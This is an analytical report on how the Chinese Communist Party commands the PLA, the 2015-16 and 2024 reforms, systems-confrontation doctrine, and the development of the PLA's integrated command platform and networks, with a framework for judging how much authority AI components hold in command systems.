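# PLA integrated command platforms, centralized command and the authority of AI

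## How the Communist Party commands the Chinese military

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, has spent two decades joining its services' separate command software, sensors and communications into shared systems, and it is now adding artificial intelligence (AI) to them. By most outside accounts, PLA command is also centralized, with senior headquarters keeping decisions that subordinates could otherwise make. Does this centralization give AI more authority in Chinese command systems than in comparable American designs?

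The PLA belongs to the Chinese Communist Party, not to the Chinese state, and its primary task is still to secure the party's rule, Wirth (2025) writes in *The Transformation of the Chinese People's Liberation Army into a 'World-class Military'*, a study for the German research institute SWP. The party commands the PLA through the Central Military Commission (CMC), a small committee under the party leader, Xi Jinping. Six officers typically sit on it with him, according to *How China Fights in Large-Scale Combat Operations*, a paper from the US Army's Training and Doctrine Command (TRADOC). After a run of purges, only one officer, General Zhang Shengmin, remained in late October 2026, ABC News reported in *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026).

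Like other large militaries, the PLA consists of services: an army, a navy, an air force and a Rocket Force, which operates most of its land-based missiles. A service headquarters prepares forces; the navy's, for example, recruits sailors, maintains ships and trains crews. A joint headquarters puts trained units from several services under one commander and one plan. In the blockade of a port, for instance, ships stop merchant vessels while fighters keep enemy aircraft away from the ships, and missile units threaten any fleet that tries to break through. Even if each service planned its own part well, the fighters could still take off an hour late or fly through the path of their own side's missiles, so someone has to be responsible for the whole timetable.

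### The system before 2015

Until the end of 2015, no one in the PLA was responsible for joint command in peacetime. Four General Departments, which Wirth describes as self-contained fiefdoms, reported to the Central Military Commission (CMC), and each was headed by a CMC member. Seven military regions sat below them. The navy and air force had their own headquarters, but the army did not, because the General Departments and military regions did that work for it. The bodies above all the services were therefore, in practice, army organizations.

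A regional naval or air commander served as deputy to the head of the military region and, in peacetime, also reported to his service chief in Beijing. *Coming to a (New) Theater Near You*, Burke and Chan's chapter in a US National Defense University volume on the reforms, gives this dual reporting as one reason the regions never became joint headquarters. Another reason was that the regions spent most of their effort on administration, and in a war a temporary headquarters from Beijing would have taken over the fighting. That happened in 1979, when the General Staff Department set up a separate body to run the war against Vietnam while the regions along the border continued their own operations.

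The arrangement suited the all-out war with a long warning time that Chinese leaders then expected, but it was much less suited to a sudden crisis over Taiwan. It also hampered training, since troops could not rehearse with a command staff that did not yet exist. The PLA had written joint operations into its doctrine as early as 1999, but Burke and Chan note that in the years that followed, each service built sound command links up and down its own ranks and neglected links to the others. Much of the later work on shared software is meant to fix the weak links between services.

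### The reform of 2015–16

The party leadership adopted a reform program in November 2013, and Xi chaired the group that steered it. The reorganization began on December 31, 2015, according to *The PLA's New Joint Doctrine*, by the American research organization CNA.

The reorganization began at the top, where the CMC abolished the four General Departments and divided their work among fifteen smaller bodies that answer directly to it. The most important of these for operations is the Joint Staff Department, which draws up war plans, organizes joint training and checks whether units are ready to fight. The army got its own headquarters, which put it on the same footing as the navy and the air force. The missile troops, previously called the Second Artillery, became a full service named the Rocket Force. In 2017 the service commanders also lost their seats on the CMC.

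Five theater commands replaced the seven regions. The Eastern Theater faces Taiwan and the East China Sea, the Southern Theater the South China Sea, the Western Theater the border with India, and the Northern Theater the Korean Peninsula. The Central Theater guards the capital and holds reserves. Official Chinese language describes each one as the "only supreme" joint command in its direction. *China Security Report 2022* (2022), from Japan's defense research institute, NIDS, quotes this phrase in judging that the theaters have more authority than the regions had. The theaters also have fewer distractions, since duties such as mobilization went to a department of the CMC.

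A slogan sums up the division of labor: the CMC takes overall charge, the theaters fight, the services build. *Understanding the PLA's Command and Leadership System* (Prathibha, 2022) describes the result as two chains of command, both starting at the CMC. Combat orders run through the theaters to the troops, and orders about equipment, administration and force development run through the services. A destroyer captain, for example, gets a new radar through the navy and missions from the theater.

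In practice, the split between combat command and administration is less clean than the slogan suggests. The theater's navy headquarters belongs to both chains, since Wirth lists both directing combat operations and routine administration among its duties. TRADOC's analysts expect that in wartime such service headquarters would mostly lose independent operational control and work as parts of the theater's joint command, though no war has tested either description.

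The theaters direct combat from joint operations command centers, permanent headquarters staffed around the clock. Each of the five theaters has one, and so does the CMC. *淺談中共聯合作戰指揮中心體制* (Hsu 2024), a survey of the centers in a Taiwanese army journal, places the CMC's center underground in the hills west of Beijing, with Xi as its commander-in-chief. Officers from all the services work in the centers at dozens of specialist seats, such as early warning and airspace, and each seat has its own access rights to the software. Before standing a watch alone, an officer must pass a course and an examination that covers the command software and the rules for incidents at sea and in the air.

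The CMC's command center began under the Joint Staff Department. According to research summarized in Exovera's *Conference Summary Report* (2024), it has since become a separate body at the same level as the department. If that is correct, Xi's orders to the theater commands no longer have to pass through the staff that writes the plans.

The Eastern Theater's center ran both of the large exercises around Taiwan in 2024, the first of which included coast guard ships, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Annual Report to Congress* (2025). Exercises are the best available evidence of how the centers are used, because the PLA has not fought for decades.

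### One order, from Beijing to a ship and a missile brigade

Suppose the CMC decides to close a stretch of water near Taiwan. Its command center passes the decision to the Eastern Theater's center in Nanjing, where the staff turns it into a joint plan. The theater assigns parts of the plan to its subcenters. TRADOC counts six in wartime: land, sea, air, conventional missiles, logistics, and one for space, cyber and network units. The theater's navy supplies the sea subcenter, which sends the order to a task group, whose commander passes it to a destroyer. Task groups are temporary, so two ships that share a home base and a peacetime superior may come under different commanders during an operation.

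Orders reach missile brigades by an unusual route because the theaters have no rocket force headquarters, only army, air force and, on the coast, navy headquarters. In China Brief's *Integrating the PLA Rocket Force into Conventional Theater Operations*, US Air Force analyst Roderick Lee describes how an officer at the "conventional missile seat" in the theater's center directs operations through a Rocket Force base, a corps-level formation that oversees about six launch brigades. The base's duty office also serves as the theater's missile subcenter. The base passes the order to a brigade such as the 617th Launch Brigade, which has short-range ballistic missiles.

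Theater commanders may control only the shorter-range missiles. The same article found five Rocket Force units that PLA media had labeled as theater units. Apart from a training regiment and one probable exception, they had short-range ballistic missiles or cruise missiles that could reach roughly the first island chain, the line of islands that starts with Japan and runs south past Taiwan. Lee inferred that the CMC probably keeps control of the longer-range DF-21D and DF-26, even when they carry conventional warheads, because they are meant for strategic targets. This inference rests on only five units, and the labels date from 2020 or before.

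The evidence is firmer for nuclear weapons. A nuclear strike needs approval from what Chinese texts call the Supreme Command, which TRADOC takes to mean Xi and the highest party leaders. Burke and Chan cite a Chinese newspaper article that explicitly says nuclear weapons cannot be assigned to the theaters. Hsu infers that the CMC's center controls nuclear missile launches, including those from the navy's ballistic missile submarines. If so, these submarines and the navy's destroyers would take orders from headquarters in different cities.

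The CMC also controls the forces that run satellites, cyber operations and military networks. The 2024 reform confirmed this arrangement when it split one large support force into three. This matters more for command software than the nuclear rule does, because a theater commander can order a ship to sea on his own authority, but the satellites that find the target and the network that transmits the operational picture belong to forces under Beijing. Officers from those forces can work in his subcenter, and his staff can request support. When an operation involves two theaters, the level above them must choose between competing requests.

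Joint doctrine issued in November 2020 sets out command rights within the theaters, but the PLA has not published it. Except for nuclear forces, the division of authority between the theaters and the CMC described here is therefore based on unit labels, official slogans and outside analysts' judgment.

### Command software and the authority of AI

A *command information system* is the PLA's term for the software, networks and sensor feeds that commanders use to see the situation, make decisions and give orders. The nearest American term is C4ISR (command, control, communications, computers, intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance). An everyday example is the situation map. *PLA Theater Joint Intelligence* (McCauley, 2017) describes how intelligence centers for land, sea and air can each keep their own map, and how the theater's center merges these into one digital map for command posts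 down to the regiment. Officers can display enemy positions, weather or obstacles on this map as separate layers.

The *integration layer* of a command system is the shared software and data services that connect sensors, headquarters and weapons units. When a navy radar picks up a ship, the layer delivers the contact in a form that an army headquarters can read, so that both see the same ship in the same place. Without the layer, someone has to report the contact by telephone. The PLA's main effort to build this layer is its integrated command platform, a common software foundation for the armed services.

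Chinese officers have a practical reason to want machines in this work. According to a newspaper article that Prathibha cites, commanders without an efficient command system spend 85 percent of their time sorting information and 15 percent on the fighting. Those figures look more like a rule of thumb than a measurement, but McCauley writes that tactical intelligence centers reported a similar problem in 2015, saying that more than 60 percent of the information they received was worthless.

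*AI authority* means what an AI component is allowed to do in practice, which can be far less than it is technically able to do. It has four measures.

*Reach* is the number of units and data sources that the component connects to. A program that predicts engine failures has far more reach when it is connected to every ship in a fleet than when it runs on one destroyer.

*Permission* is what a program is allowed to do: read, recommend or task. A supply program with permission to read can read how much fuel each battalion has left. With permission to recommend, it can also propose which battalion should get fuel first, and with permission to task, it can send the trucks.

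*Discretion* is how much the component may do without human approval. An officer might let the supply program dispatch ten trucks by itself but require a signature for a hundred.

*Reversibility* is how easily people can undo what an AI system has done. They can turn trucks around with a radio call, but they cannot recall a ballistic missile after launch.

A system can rank high on some of these measures and low on others. A ship's close-in gun, set to automatic, detects an incoming missile and fires without human approval. It has high permission and discretion, and its shots are final, but its reach is limited to one ship. A program that filters reports for a theater's situation map controls no weapons and gives no orders, but if it drops a true report or marks a fishing boat as a warship, the error reaches every command post that relies on the map. An operator can correct the map in seconds,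 but a regiment may already have moved by then. In 2017, intelligence staff still made most of the decisions about what subordinate units would receive, and McCauley expected automated systems to help more over time.

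## Why the PLA treats war as a contest between systems

PLA theorists want every headquarters, sensor and weapon on shared networks because they think the outcome of modern wars depends on how well each side's forces work together. On this view, a country can lose with most of its ships and soldiers intact if its commanders can no longer see the battle or reach their units. Several of the theory's terms sound almost alike in English.

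### Four terms that sound alike

Chinese has two common words for "system". A *xitong* does a particular job, as a radar network does, while a *tixi*, usually translated as "system of systems", is a larger whole made of several xitong. Which word fits depends on the observer's viewpoint. In *Systems Confrontation and System Destruction Warfare*, a study for the American research organization RAND, Engstrom (2018) explains that a personal computer is a tixi to someone looking at its hard drive and monitor, but a xitong to someone looking at the computer network it belongs to.

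In *system-of-systems operations*, units from several services fight as one tixi, with information networks joining their sensors, headquarters, weapons and supplies. The PLA's 2011 dictionary of military terms defines the ability to do this as a capability that fuses separate units and functions, with the command and information system as their "link and support" (translated by Sugiura (2022) in *The PLA's Pursuit of Enhanced Joint Operations Capabilities*, the main part of the NIDS report on the reforms). For example, a missile brigade might fire at a ship that a navy drone has found, while an electronic warfare unit jams the ship's defenses, instead of being limited to targets it can detect with its own radar.

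PLA officers use the phrase *systems confrontation* to mean that modern war is a contest between the two sides' whole operational systems, and that comparing individual units, services or weapons will not predict the winner.

*System destruction warfare* is a method of winning such a contest. The attacker paralyzes the enemy's system by striking its *nodes*, the parts on which others depend. The enemy then "loses the will and ability to resist", according to a PLA book that Engstrom cites. TRADOC describes a node as any target whose loss weakens other enemy systems. An airfield's fuel depot would be a node, for example, because losing it grounds undamaged aircraft.

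Engstrom found four kinds of target in the PLA literature. Data links and network sites generally come first, because every other function needs information. Essential capabilities such as command and reconnaissance come next, followed by the physical sites that house them. Engstrom notes that attacking all those sites could take a great many successful precision strikes across a wide battlefield. The last target is the enemy's timing. PLA writers divide every operation into a cycle of reconnaissance, control, attack and evaluation. If a strike destroys a launcher just before its order to fire arrives, the enemy's staff must notice the loss, find another launcher and begin the cycle again.

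*Multi-domain precision warfare* adds data analysis and AI to the search for nodes. According to TRADOC, the PLA adopted it as its core operational concept in 2021. SpaceNews's summary of the Pentagon's 2024 report on China describes it as a combination of AI, big data and space technology. Exovera's *PLA Use of Multi Domain Mesh Networks* (2025) says that linked networks will join the services' communications, and that AI will identify key targets and help strike them with the best-placed weapons. The concept is better evidence of what the PLA wants than of what it has fielded, because Exovera describes these capabilities in the future tense and Xi was still calling for closer integration at a military training conference in early 2025.

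### From the Gulf War to intelligentization

In 1991 an American-led coalition drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait. PLA analysts concluded that Iraqi forces had largely stopped functioning by the time the war was decided, so the coalition had not needed to annihilate them. The Kosovo war of 1999 was an even clearer case, since NATO won while Yugoslavia's forces survived relatively intact.

The PLA changed its doctrine in 1993 to prepare for "local wars under high-technology conditions". Sugiura writes that command networks and sensors now counted as critical assets alongside firepower and mobility. A campaign guideline from the same era, "integrated operations, key point strikes", already contained both aims of the later theory, which were to connect the PLA's own forces and break up the enemy's.

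*Informatization*, the PLA's word for building digital networks and data into military operations, moved to the center of doctrine around 2004. The idea of *integrated joint operations* came with it. Earlier joint campaigns had mainly combined land, sea and air forces. The new concept added space, cyberspace, the electromagnetic spectrum and what the PLA calls the cognitive domain, meaning what people perceive and believe. It also made networks the basis of joint operations.

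PLA writers admitted that the PLA could not yet fight this way. As of 2013, they considered mechanization unfinished and informatization barely begun. They settled for "coordinated joint operations", in which the services follow a prearranged plan, and treated integrated joint operations as a medium- to long-term goal.

*People's Liberation Army Operational Concepts*, another RAND study, by Burke, Gunness and colleagues, credits Hu Jintao, then China's leader, with ordering the PLA in 2005 to master system-of-systems operations. The official phrase was "information system-based system of systems operational capability". While "integrated joint operations" described a way of fighting, the new phrase named the ability it required and identified the command and information system as what would hold the force together.

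Around 2014 the doctrine's name changed from "local wars under the conditions of informatization" to "informatized local wars". Burke and colleagues explain that the new name recast information, previously a condition commanders had to cope with, as an instrument for winning.

In October 2017 Xi told the party congress that the PLA should improve its "joint operations capability based on network information systems". The added word "network" put more weight on infrastructure that the whole PLA shares. A PLA manual that Sugiura cites describes operations that run on networks, cloud computing and terminals, with the armed services sharing information. In the manual's list of capabilities, precision attack from land, sea, air and space replaced separate entries for firepower and assault. The "three warfares" (public opinion, psychological and legal warfare) lost their own entry, although parts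 of them remained under information attack.

On November 7, 2020, the CMC adopted the *Guidelines on Joint Operations (Trial)*, the PLA's first new joint doctrine in twenty years. The text is secret, so CNA worked from 37 Chinese articles about it, many of which repeated the same official phrases. Officials said that joint operations had become the basic form of combat. One general at the Academy of Military Science added that this was true at any scale, which CNA identifies as a change from earlier thinking. The guidelines also turned a theory into rules. An officer of the CMC's Joint Staff Department called them a top-level law that binds all lower operations regulations.

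*Intelligentization* is the PLA's term for building AI into weapons, command and support. Xi called for faster work on it in 2017, and the 2019 defense white paper described intelligent warfare as "on the horizon". Informatization was meant to get information to the people making decisions, whereas Chinese scholars of intelligentized warfare write about people and machines making command decisions jointly, and about attacks by swarms of unmanned vehicles. Some contributors to the PLA's newspaper went further and proposed abandoning the traditional unit structure to suit AI-led operations, but Sugiura treats these as personal views. As of 2021, the PLA had not adopted intelligentized warfare as official doctrine. Xi said that mechanization, informatization and intelligentization should advance together, which suggests that none was complete.

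### The parts of an operational system

An *operational system* is the force that the PLA would assemble for a particular campaign, such as a blockade. Most of it does not exist in peacetime, but the theater's command organization and much of its intelligence apparatus do, and the PLA would add people and equipment to them. Engstrom lists five components of an operational system.

| Component | Main job | What it includes |
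| --- | --- | --- |
| Command | Direct the whole operation | Commanders and staffs, command posts, the command information system |
| Firepower strike | Attack physical targets | Air, space, missile, naval and land forces |
| Information confrontation | Attack enemy information systems and defend its own | Electronic, cyber and psychological warfare units |
| Reconnaissance intelligence | Find targets and follow events | Sensors in space, in the air, at sea and on the ground |
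| Support | Keep the other components working | Logistics, equipment, communications, weather services |

All of them depend on command. Reports from satellites and aircraft feed the shared situation map, which staff officers use to assign targets to missile and jamming units and to decide where fuel and ammunition should go. Reconnaissance units then check whether the strike worked. If command fails, the satellites still take pictures and the launchers still have missiles, but nobody uses the pictures to assign targets to the launchers.

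A 2013 PLA textbook that Engstrom cites gives software a large part in this work. In the textbook's design, one program calculates how to deploy forces, compares possible orders, drafts and transmits the chosen ones, and suggests changes as the battle develops. But Engstrom warns that many components of the operational system were aspirational. In 2018 the PLA still lacked the early-warning satellites that its books included in the system, and outsiders could not tell whether its networks were robust enough to connect all its parts.

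Chinese authors count the components differently. Some merge firepower and information confrontation to get four, while others split firepower into three to get seven, but the functions are much the same. A list from the Academy of Military Science, reported by Sugiura, differs more because it separates the information infrastructure from command, whereas Engstrom's scheme puts it inside the command system. The academy lists five functional systems plus a common communications and data infrastructure for the whole PLA, comparable to the US military's Global Information Grid.

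TRADOC's 2025 account keeps Engstrom's five components but describes the command system mainly as the links that connect the others. It also sorts enemy targets by level. For example, national command centers are strategic targets and corps command posts are operational ones. Multi-domain precision warfare brought a further revision by giving the electromagnetic spectrum and the cognitive domain the same rank as land, sea, air, space and cyberspace.

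Chinese planners also apply the theory to themselves. RAND's *Gaining victory in systems warfare* (2023) found that systems concepts shape how they judge the military balance with the United States, including which weaknesses they see in their own forces. The Pentagon's latest annual report on China, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), describes a PLA that is quickly working lessons from the war in Ukraine into its forces and training. These include lessons about autonomous vehicles and distributed satellite communications, in which the loss of any one satellite would not cut off every user.

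### What a backup is worth

A calculation with invented numbers shows why the PLA cares about both links and backups. Suppose an operation needs five components at once, each works 90 percent of the time, and their failures are independent. The chance that all five work is 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 59 percent. If each component has an equally reliable, independent backup, a component and its backup both fail only 1 percent of the time. The chance that all five pairs work is then 0.99 to the fifth power, or about 95 percent.

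The same arithmetic explains the appeal of system destruction warfare. If jamming cuts the availability of the command component from 90 to 50 percent, the system without backups falls from 59 to 33 percent, although the enemy has not touched the other four components. The system with backups falls only to 72 percent, even if the jamming hits the spare command post just as hard. PLA textbooks express the benefit of linking systems as "1 + 1 > 2" and the effect of a badly damaged part as "1 + 1 < 2".

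Backups also have to be connected to the units that rely on them. A navy radar can replace a damaged air force radar only if the missile brigade can receive the navy's data. If it can't, extra navy radars won't help, however many there are. This is the practical reason for joining the services' systems.

But the network can become the weak point. If all five pairs depend on one network that works 90 percent of the time, the 95 percent falls to about 86 percent. Real failures are also rarely independent, because a cut cable or software fault can disable a main post and its backup together. The PLA's integrated command platform would carry the risk of a shared software fault wherever both posts ran the same version.

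The PLA's command post designs include a good deal of redundancy. The main post, where the commander works, is likely to be underground. An alternate post under the deputy commander has its own operations, intelligence and support departments and can take over if the main post moves or an attack destroys it. Forward posts may be on ships or aircraft.

### Connection and control

An army that fights as a single system does not necessarily need a single decision-maker. Two destroyers can share radar contacts over the same data link whether or not their captains need permission from headquarters in Nanjing to fire. Similarly, an AI program's reach depends on its connections, but the rules of command determine what it may do and how much it may decide on its own.

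Several PLA texts discuss connecting forces without calling for centralized decisions. The 2011 dictionary's definitions of integrated joint operations and of system-of-systems capability mention networks and information systems but do not specify where decisions should be made. The 2015 defense white paper called for seamlessly linked forces whose platforms could act both independently and in coordination. Scholars at the PLA's National Defense University wanted to replace the vertical chain of command with a flat "mesh-type" one that joined theater headquarters, brigades and battalions.

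A flat structure can serve either purpose, however. It would let a battalion get data from its neighbors without waiting for headquarters, but also let a theater commander skip the brigade and direct the battalion himself. The 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, an academy textbook, is similarly ambiguous when it expresses the ambition to "break through the hierarchical differentiation" between strategic, operational and tactical levels. Burke and colleagues take this to mean that the services should work together at every level, but it could equally describe Beijing giving orders to a battalion.

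Other texts mention networks and unified command together but do not argue that networks require unified command. The manual behind the 2017 wording defines the *capability* for networked joint operations without mentioning who commands, but its definition of the *operations* themselves places the forces under the "unified command" of a joint headquarters. The National Defense University's 2020 textbook on strategy includes networks and unified command in a single definition. Major General Chen Rongdi, of the Academy of Military Science, also paired the two when he discussed the 2020 guidelines. In CNA's translation, he expected "integrated joint operations under the unified command of a joint operations command organization".

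Unified command puts one officer in charge of all the services involved. It differs from centralized command because that officer can still delegate a great deal. TRADOC conflates the two when it describes the service headquarters' expected loss of wartime control as centralization. This change would move authority from service commanders to the joint commander of the same theater, not from the theater to Beijing.

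The best argument for central control comes from system destruction warfare. According to TRADOC, the PLA prefers to strike many nodes at the same time so that the enemy cannot recover from one blow before the next. Someone with a view of the whole enemy system has to choose the nodes and set the time. A brigade that fired early at a target it chose itself could spoil the surprise for every other unit. This is a good reason to choose the most important targets centrally, but a weaker reason to control how each unit carries out its part, because a headquarters can set the target and time and let the brigade choose the launch site and route.

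Delegation also lets a unit keep operating without new orders after its data link goes down. PLA theorists should appreciate this advantage, since they plan to attack an enemy's data links first and must expect the enemy to do the same. Cozad (2023), in a slide briefing on RAND's follow-up study, listed skilled forces, flexible use of them and innovation among the things the PLA thinks systems warfare requires. Forces are hard to use flexibly if every change of plan has to go up the chain of command and back.

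PLA writers treated close adherence to a plan as a sign of immaturity. They expected "coordinated" operations to give way to integrated ones as information systems improved. Around 2013, scholars at the National Defense University thought that, for the time being, small units could hardly conduct joint operations without command and support from the campaign level above them. Some of the central control they described therefore compensated for poor connections, and better networks would weaken the case for it.

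The PLA's alternate command post protects an operation against the loss of its commander by keeping a second headquarters ready to take over. A military can also give subordinates standing authority to continue, but the PLA's command-post design relies on duplicating the central headquarters.

Part of the explanation is political. The party insisted on a loyal army decades before systems theory existed, and Wirth sees that insistence throughout the PLA's organizational culture. It gives Chinese leaders a reason to keep decisions at the top, whatever their theorists conclude about networks.

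## The integrated command platform and the forces that run it

The PLA began computerizing command decades before its theorists wrote about systems confrontation. In 1973 Premier Zhou Enlai approved a pilot project in the missile force, as Kania (2025) recounts in *Command Confrontation*, a paper for the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies. The CMC expanded the work in 1978, and during the 1980s "command automation" systems spread across the armed forces. Many of these systems worked well individually, but they had been developed separately and could exchange very little data.

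Passing radar contacts by telephone is slow. Suppose a navy radar station records ships by latitude and longitude, while an army coastal unit's software uses map grid squares. If reading out a position and retyping it takes ten minutes, a ship moving at 30 knots will be five nautical miles from where the army's screen shows it.

After the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96, in which the United States sent aircraft carriers to the area, the PLA began installing a system called Qu Dian in southeast China as a regional remedy. According to *China C4ISR and Counter-Intervention* (Dahm 2024), testimony to a US congressional commission, Qu Dian reportedly covered every military region by 2008. It gave them high-speed communications and, for the first time, automated command of China's defenses. The CMC also issued regulations meant to standardize command automation, but neither Qu Dian nor the regulations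 gave the services common software.

### Six years at the 61st Research Institute

In 2003 the 61st Research Institute, an information technology center inside the General Staff Department, started work on the integrated command platform (ICP). *Enabling Information-Based System of System Operations* (Pollpeter, Anderson and colleagues, 2014), a University of California research brief based on Chinese publications, is the main outside account of the project. The brief describes the ICP as a computing platform that connects the information systems of different services and units so they can send, process and store data in a shared environment. A unit using it can take in tens of thousands of pieces of data at once from many sources.

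The work took six years. One Chinese source gives five years as the limit for delivering a large command system, so the ICP was slow by the PLA's own standard. It was not unusually slow for a large military software project, since these often run far over time and budget. About 8,000 people took part, from more than 300 military units, defense companies, civilian institutes and other organizations. The institute modeled this team on the national programs that developed China's nuclear weapons and first satellite.

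Earlier command software had failed mainly because nobody had properly written down what it should do. Programmers did not know what officers needed, and officers did not understand joint operations well enough to tell them. The institute therefore set up a Requirements Assessment Center and worked through more than 1,000 military requirements documents before development began. Military experts proposed what the platform should do, technical experts built it, and test units checked the result. Chinese engineers had recommended this procedure for years, but Pollpeter and colleagues found no earlier large project that had used it successfully.

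The Nanjing Military Region, which faced Taiwan, seems to have strongly influenced the platform's requirements. The North China Institute of Computing Technology, part of the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), probably did much of the technical work. Some of the industrial partners did not want to use only Chinese technology because they thought the platform could not be built without substantial foreign components. A deputy commander of the Nanjing region complained that the local electronics industry could not understand the military requirements. The institute sent its own researchers to help, and it pushed out older staff in favor of younger engineers who had to compete for their jobs.

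As a result, the military was in charge of its own software. In a normal weapons program, a defense company eventually takes over final development and manufacture. No company took over the ICP, and the 61st Research Institute was still responsible for fixing problems after units had begun using it.

### One foundation, separate applications

The chief designer, Wang Jianxin, decided early on that everyone would help build the system, but that it would have a single foundation on which each service would write its own applications.

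A smartphone has a similar structure. The operating system handles storage and the network connection, and separate companies write the programs for maps or banking. In the ICP, the institute built the shared functions that move, store and process data. Each service was responsible for the programs it needed, which might include a navy program for planning a convoy's route or an army program for tracking fuel. Each service had its own targets and deadlines, under the institute's general direction.

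The rule had a political purpose as well as a technical one. It let the services keep control of their own applications, which gave them less reason to resist the common foundation. It also kept the institute's task small enough to finish, which earlier attempts to build everything in one large project were not.

For the same reason, the engineers reused existing software wherever they could. Chinese guidance at the time recommended that 80 percent of the software in a new project be mature and 20 percent new. The actual share in the ICP is unknown, but the institute replaced at least one major part, the network security software, after finding that the original did not meet its standards.

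The ICP also has an *open architecture*, meaning its parts connect through common standards that any approved developer can follow. If a unit wants a better mapping program, it can replace the old one without rewriting the message service, because the new one uses the same connection. With a closed design, the original supplier would have to make the change or at least reveal how its product stores data.

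When the foundation was ready, units worked with their own technical staff and with companies to assemble versions of the ICP that suited them, instead of receiving a finished one built for the whole PLA. Pollpeter and colleagues call this deployment "decentralized" and the result a distributed system. Headquarters in different cities can understand each other's data without all depending on one central machine in Beijing.

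This affects anyone who wants to change the platform or add AI to it, because an improvement to the foundation helps a unit only after somebody has installed it there and checked that the unit's own applications still work. Units can end up running different versions, and a headquarters that dislikes a change can delay it. "Decentralized" here describes only who builds and installs the software, not how centralized the PLA's command is.

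### Complaints from the units

Units that tried the ICP found several faults. Merging existing databases into it was hard because the old records had to follow new standards. If one depot listed a truck by manufacturer and another by load, for instance, someone had to decide which description to keep and then convert thousands of entries. Units also had trouble connecting their internal database servers to the ICP's servers.

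Users said the platform was poor at collecting, searching and analyzing information, a serious fault in software meant to spare commanders from sorting reports by hand. Logistics units complained of little automation and a lack of specialized programs. Wang's design rule may partly explain these problems, since it left specialized programs to the services. A supply unit whose service had not yet written one would have had little beyond the basic platform.

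Mobile command was another weak point. Field units lacked communications equipment and backup transmission lines, so a headquarters that worked well in a building could become much less useful once it started to move. These complaints concerned the equipment at the edges of the network more than the central design.

Chinese sources still called the ICP a success. The Shenyang Military Region reported results in 26 areas, such as managing low-level airspace and coordinating ground troops with aircraft. No published measurements support those reports, and both the praise and the complaints are anecdotes from the first years of use. Pollpeter and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the ICP was the first Chinese command system able to link all the services at any level.

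### Cables, satellites and data links

The ICP is software that relies on separate networks to carry its data. On land, the data travels mostly over the National Defense Communications Network. The PLA began converting this network to fiber-optic cable in 1994, after seeing American aircraft destroy Iraq's communications in the Gulf War. Military cables may lie in the same trenches as civilian ones, but the two networks have few connections. In some exercises, the civilian network has served as a backup. The military cables extend as far as China's artificial islands in the South China Sea. Dahm considers the military network secure and hard to disrupt, since cutting a buried cable in one place does little harm if traffic can take another route.

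Because ships and aircraft can't be connected by cable, their computers exchange positions, targets and orders over *data links*, which are radio connections that use fixed message formats. Each piece of information has its own slot in the message, so a fighter's computer can show a ship on the pilot's display without anyone speaking or typing. The PLA developed joint data links in parallel with the ICP, and Kania thinks it probably modeled them on American and NATO ones. There is no public information on how many units have them or how well they work under jamming.

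Satellites cover the longer distances. By January 2024 China had more than 359 satellites for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, according to the head of US Space Command, whom Dahm quotes. That was more than three times as many as in 2018. Most satellites in low orbit spend much of their time out of sight of Chinese ground stations, so between 2019 and 2022 China launched a second generation of Tianlian relay satellites to pass data and instructions between the low-orbit satellites and the ground.

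The PLA designed this network to defend China, and much of it is still on the mainland. A headquarters in Nanjing therefore has better connections than a destroyer far out in the Philippine Sea. *锻造可靠高效的“数智新军”* (Liu, Zou and Wang, 2026), a report in the military newspaper PLA Daily, gives an example from a warship. An engineer aboard found that one system took several minutes to load new combat data because the data passed through too many intermediate points. He and two soldiers cut the time by more than half by storing some of the data closer to the user, and other units with slow systems later adopted the method.

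### What came after the ICP

Very little is publicly known about current versions of the ICP. The best account of its construction dates from 2014. Ten years later, Dahm still treated it as the PLA's common computer architecture, but could say only which organization probably maintained it. Outsiders have no list of the units that use it and do not know how much their versions differ.

The Chinese defense industry has exhibited possible successors to the ICP. At the 2018 Zhuhai airshow, CETC showed a mission system that it said could learn independently and sum up combat experience. In 2024 the company's 28th Research Institute exhibited a "multi-domain joint combat command and control system", meant to combine intelligence from different sensors and assist commanders. Kania thinks that development almost certainly goes well beyond what companies display. That may be true, but companies exhibit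 systems to sell them, and an exhibit does not show whether the PLA bought the system, or whether it would replace the ICP or run on top of it. Similarly, the papers in which Chinese researchers propose language models for command data do not show whether the PLA uses such models.

There is better evidence that the PLA is changing how it stores and shares data. The Information Support Force now runs the military's networks, and Liu, Zou and Wang describe one of its bases building a cloud platform for the whole PLA. The design is "physically distributed, logically unified", meaning that the servers are in many places but users should see one system, with one set of data standards and one way for terminals to connect.

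The base had the same trouble that had delayed the ICP's early users. One unit put off cooperating because it feared that changing its network interface would make its systems incompatible. A team needed three months to standardize the interfaces and write adapters. In another unit, the officer in charge asked why the base was taking over "our resources". People there saw their storage devices and data as private property, and the base had to persuade them that it was not trying to take over.

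Articles of this kind in PLA Daily typically describe a party committee meeting an obstacle and overcoming it, so the reported success is weak evidence that the problem was solved. The obstacle is more believable, because an official newspaper has little reason to invent resistance to a policy the leadership supports. If the description is right, some units were still guarding their data in 2026, about seventeen years after the 61st Research Institute finished its work on the ICP.

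Under Wang's design rule, units kept their own applications and often their own databases. A common cloud platform would take over more of the storage and processing, making it easier to add a new tool for all units at once and harder for a single unit to refuse it.

### From the Strategic Support Force to three forces

Responsibility for the PLA's shared networks has moved between organizations several times. When the CMC abolished the General Staff Department in the reform of 2015–16, the organization that ran the joint networks went to the new Joint Staff Department. In 2017 or 2018 it moved to the Strategic Support Force and became the Information Communication Base. Dahm believes this base was also responsible for maintaining the ICP. The base's communications brigades, spread around the country, supported the theater commands.

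The same reform created the Strategic Support Force, which brought together satellites, cyber operations, electronic warfare and psychological warfare from several of the old General Departments. Dahm estimated its strength at 200,000 to 250,000 people, which would have made it larger than almost every military in NATO.

On April 19, 2024, Xi dissolved the Strategic Support Force. Its space branch became the Aerospace Force, its cyber branch became the Cyberspace Force, and the new Information Support Force took over the networks. All three now answer directly to the CMC, as does the older Joint Logistic Support Force. They rank one level below the theater commands. The Strategic Support Force had held the same rank as the theater commands, which made it harder for a theater to get what it wanted. Wuthnow calls the Strategic Support Force the only Xi-era reform that the leadership has reversed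 (*A New Step in China's Military Reform*, 2025).

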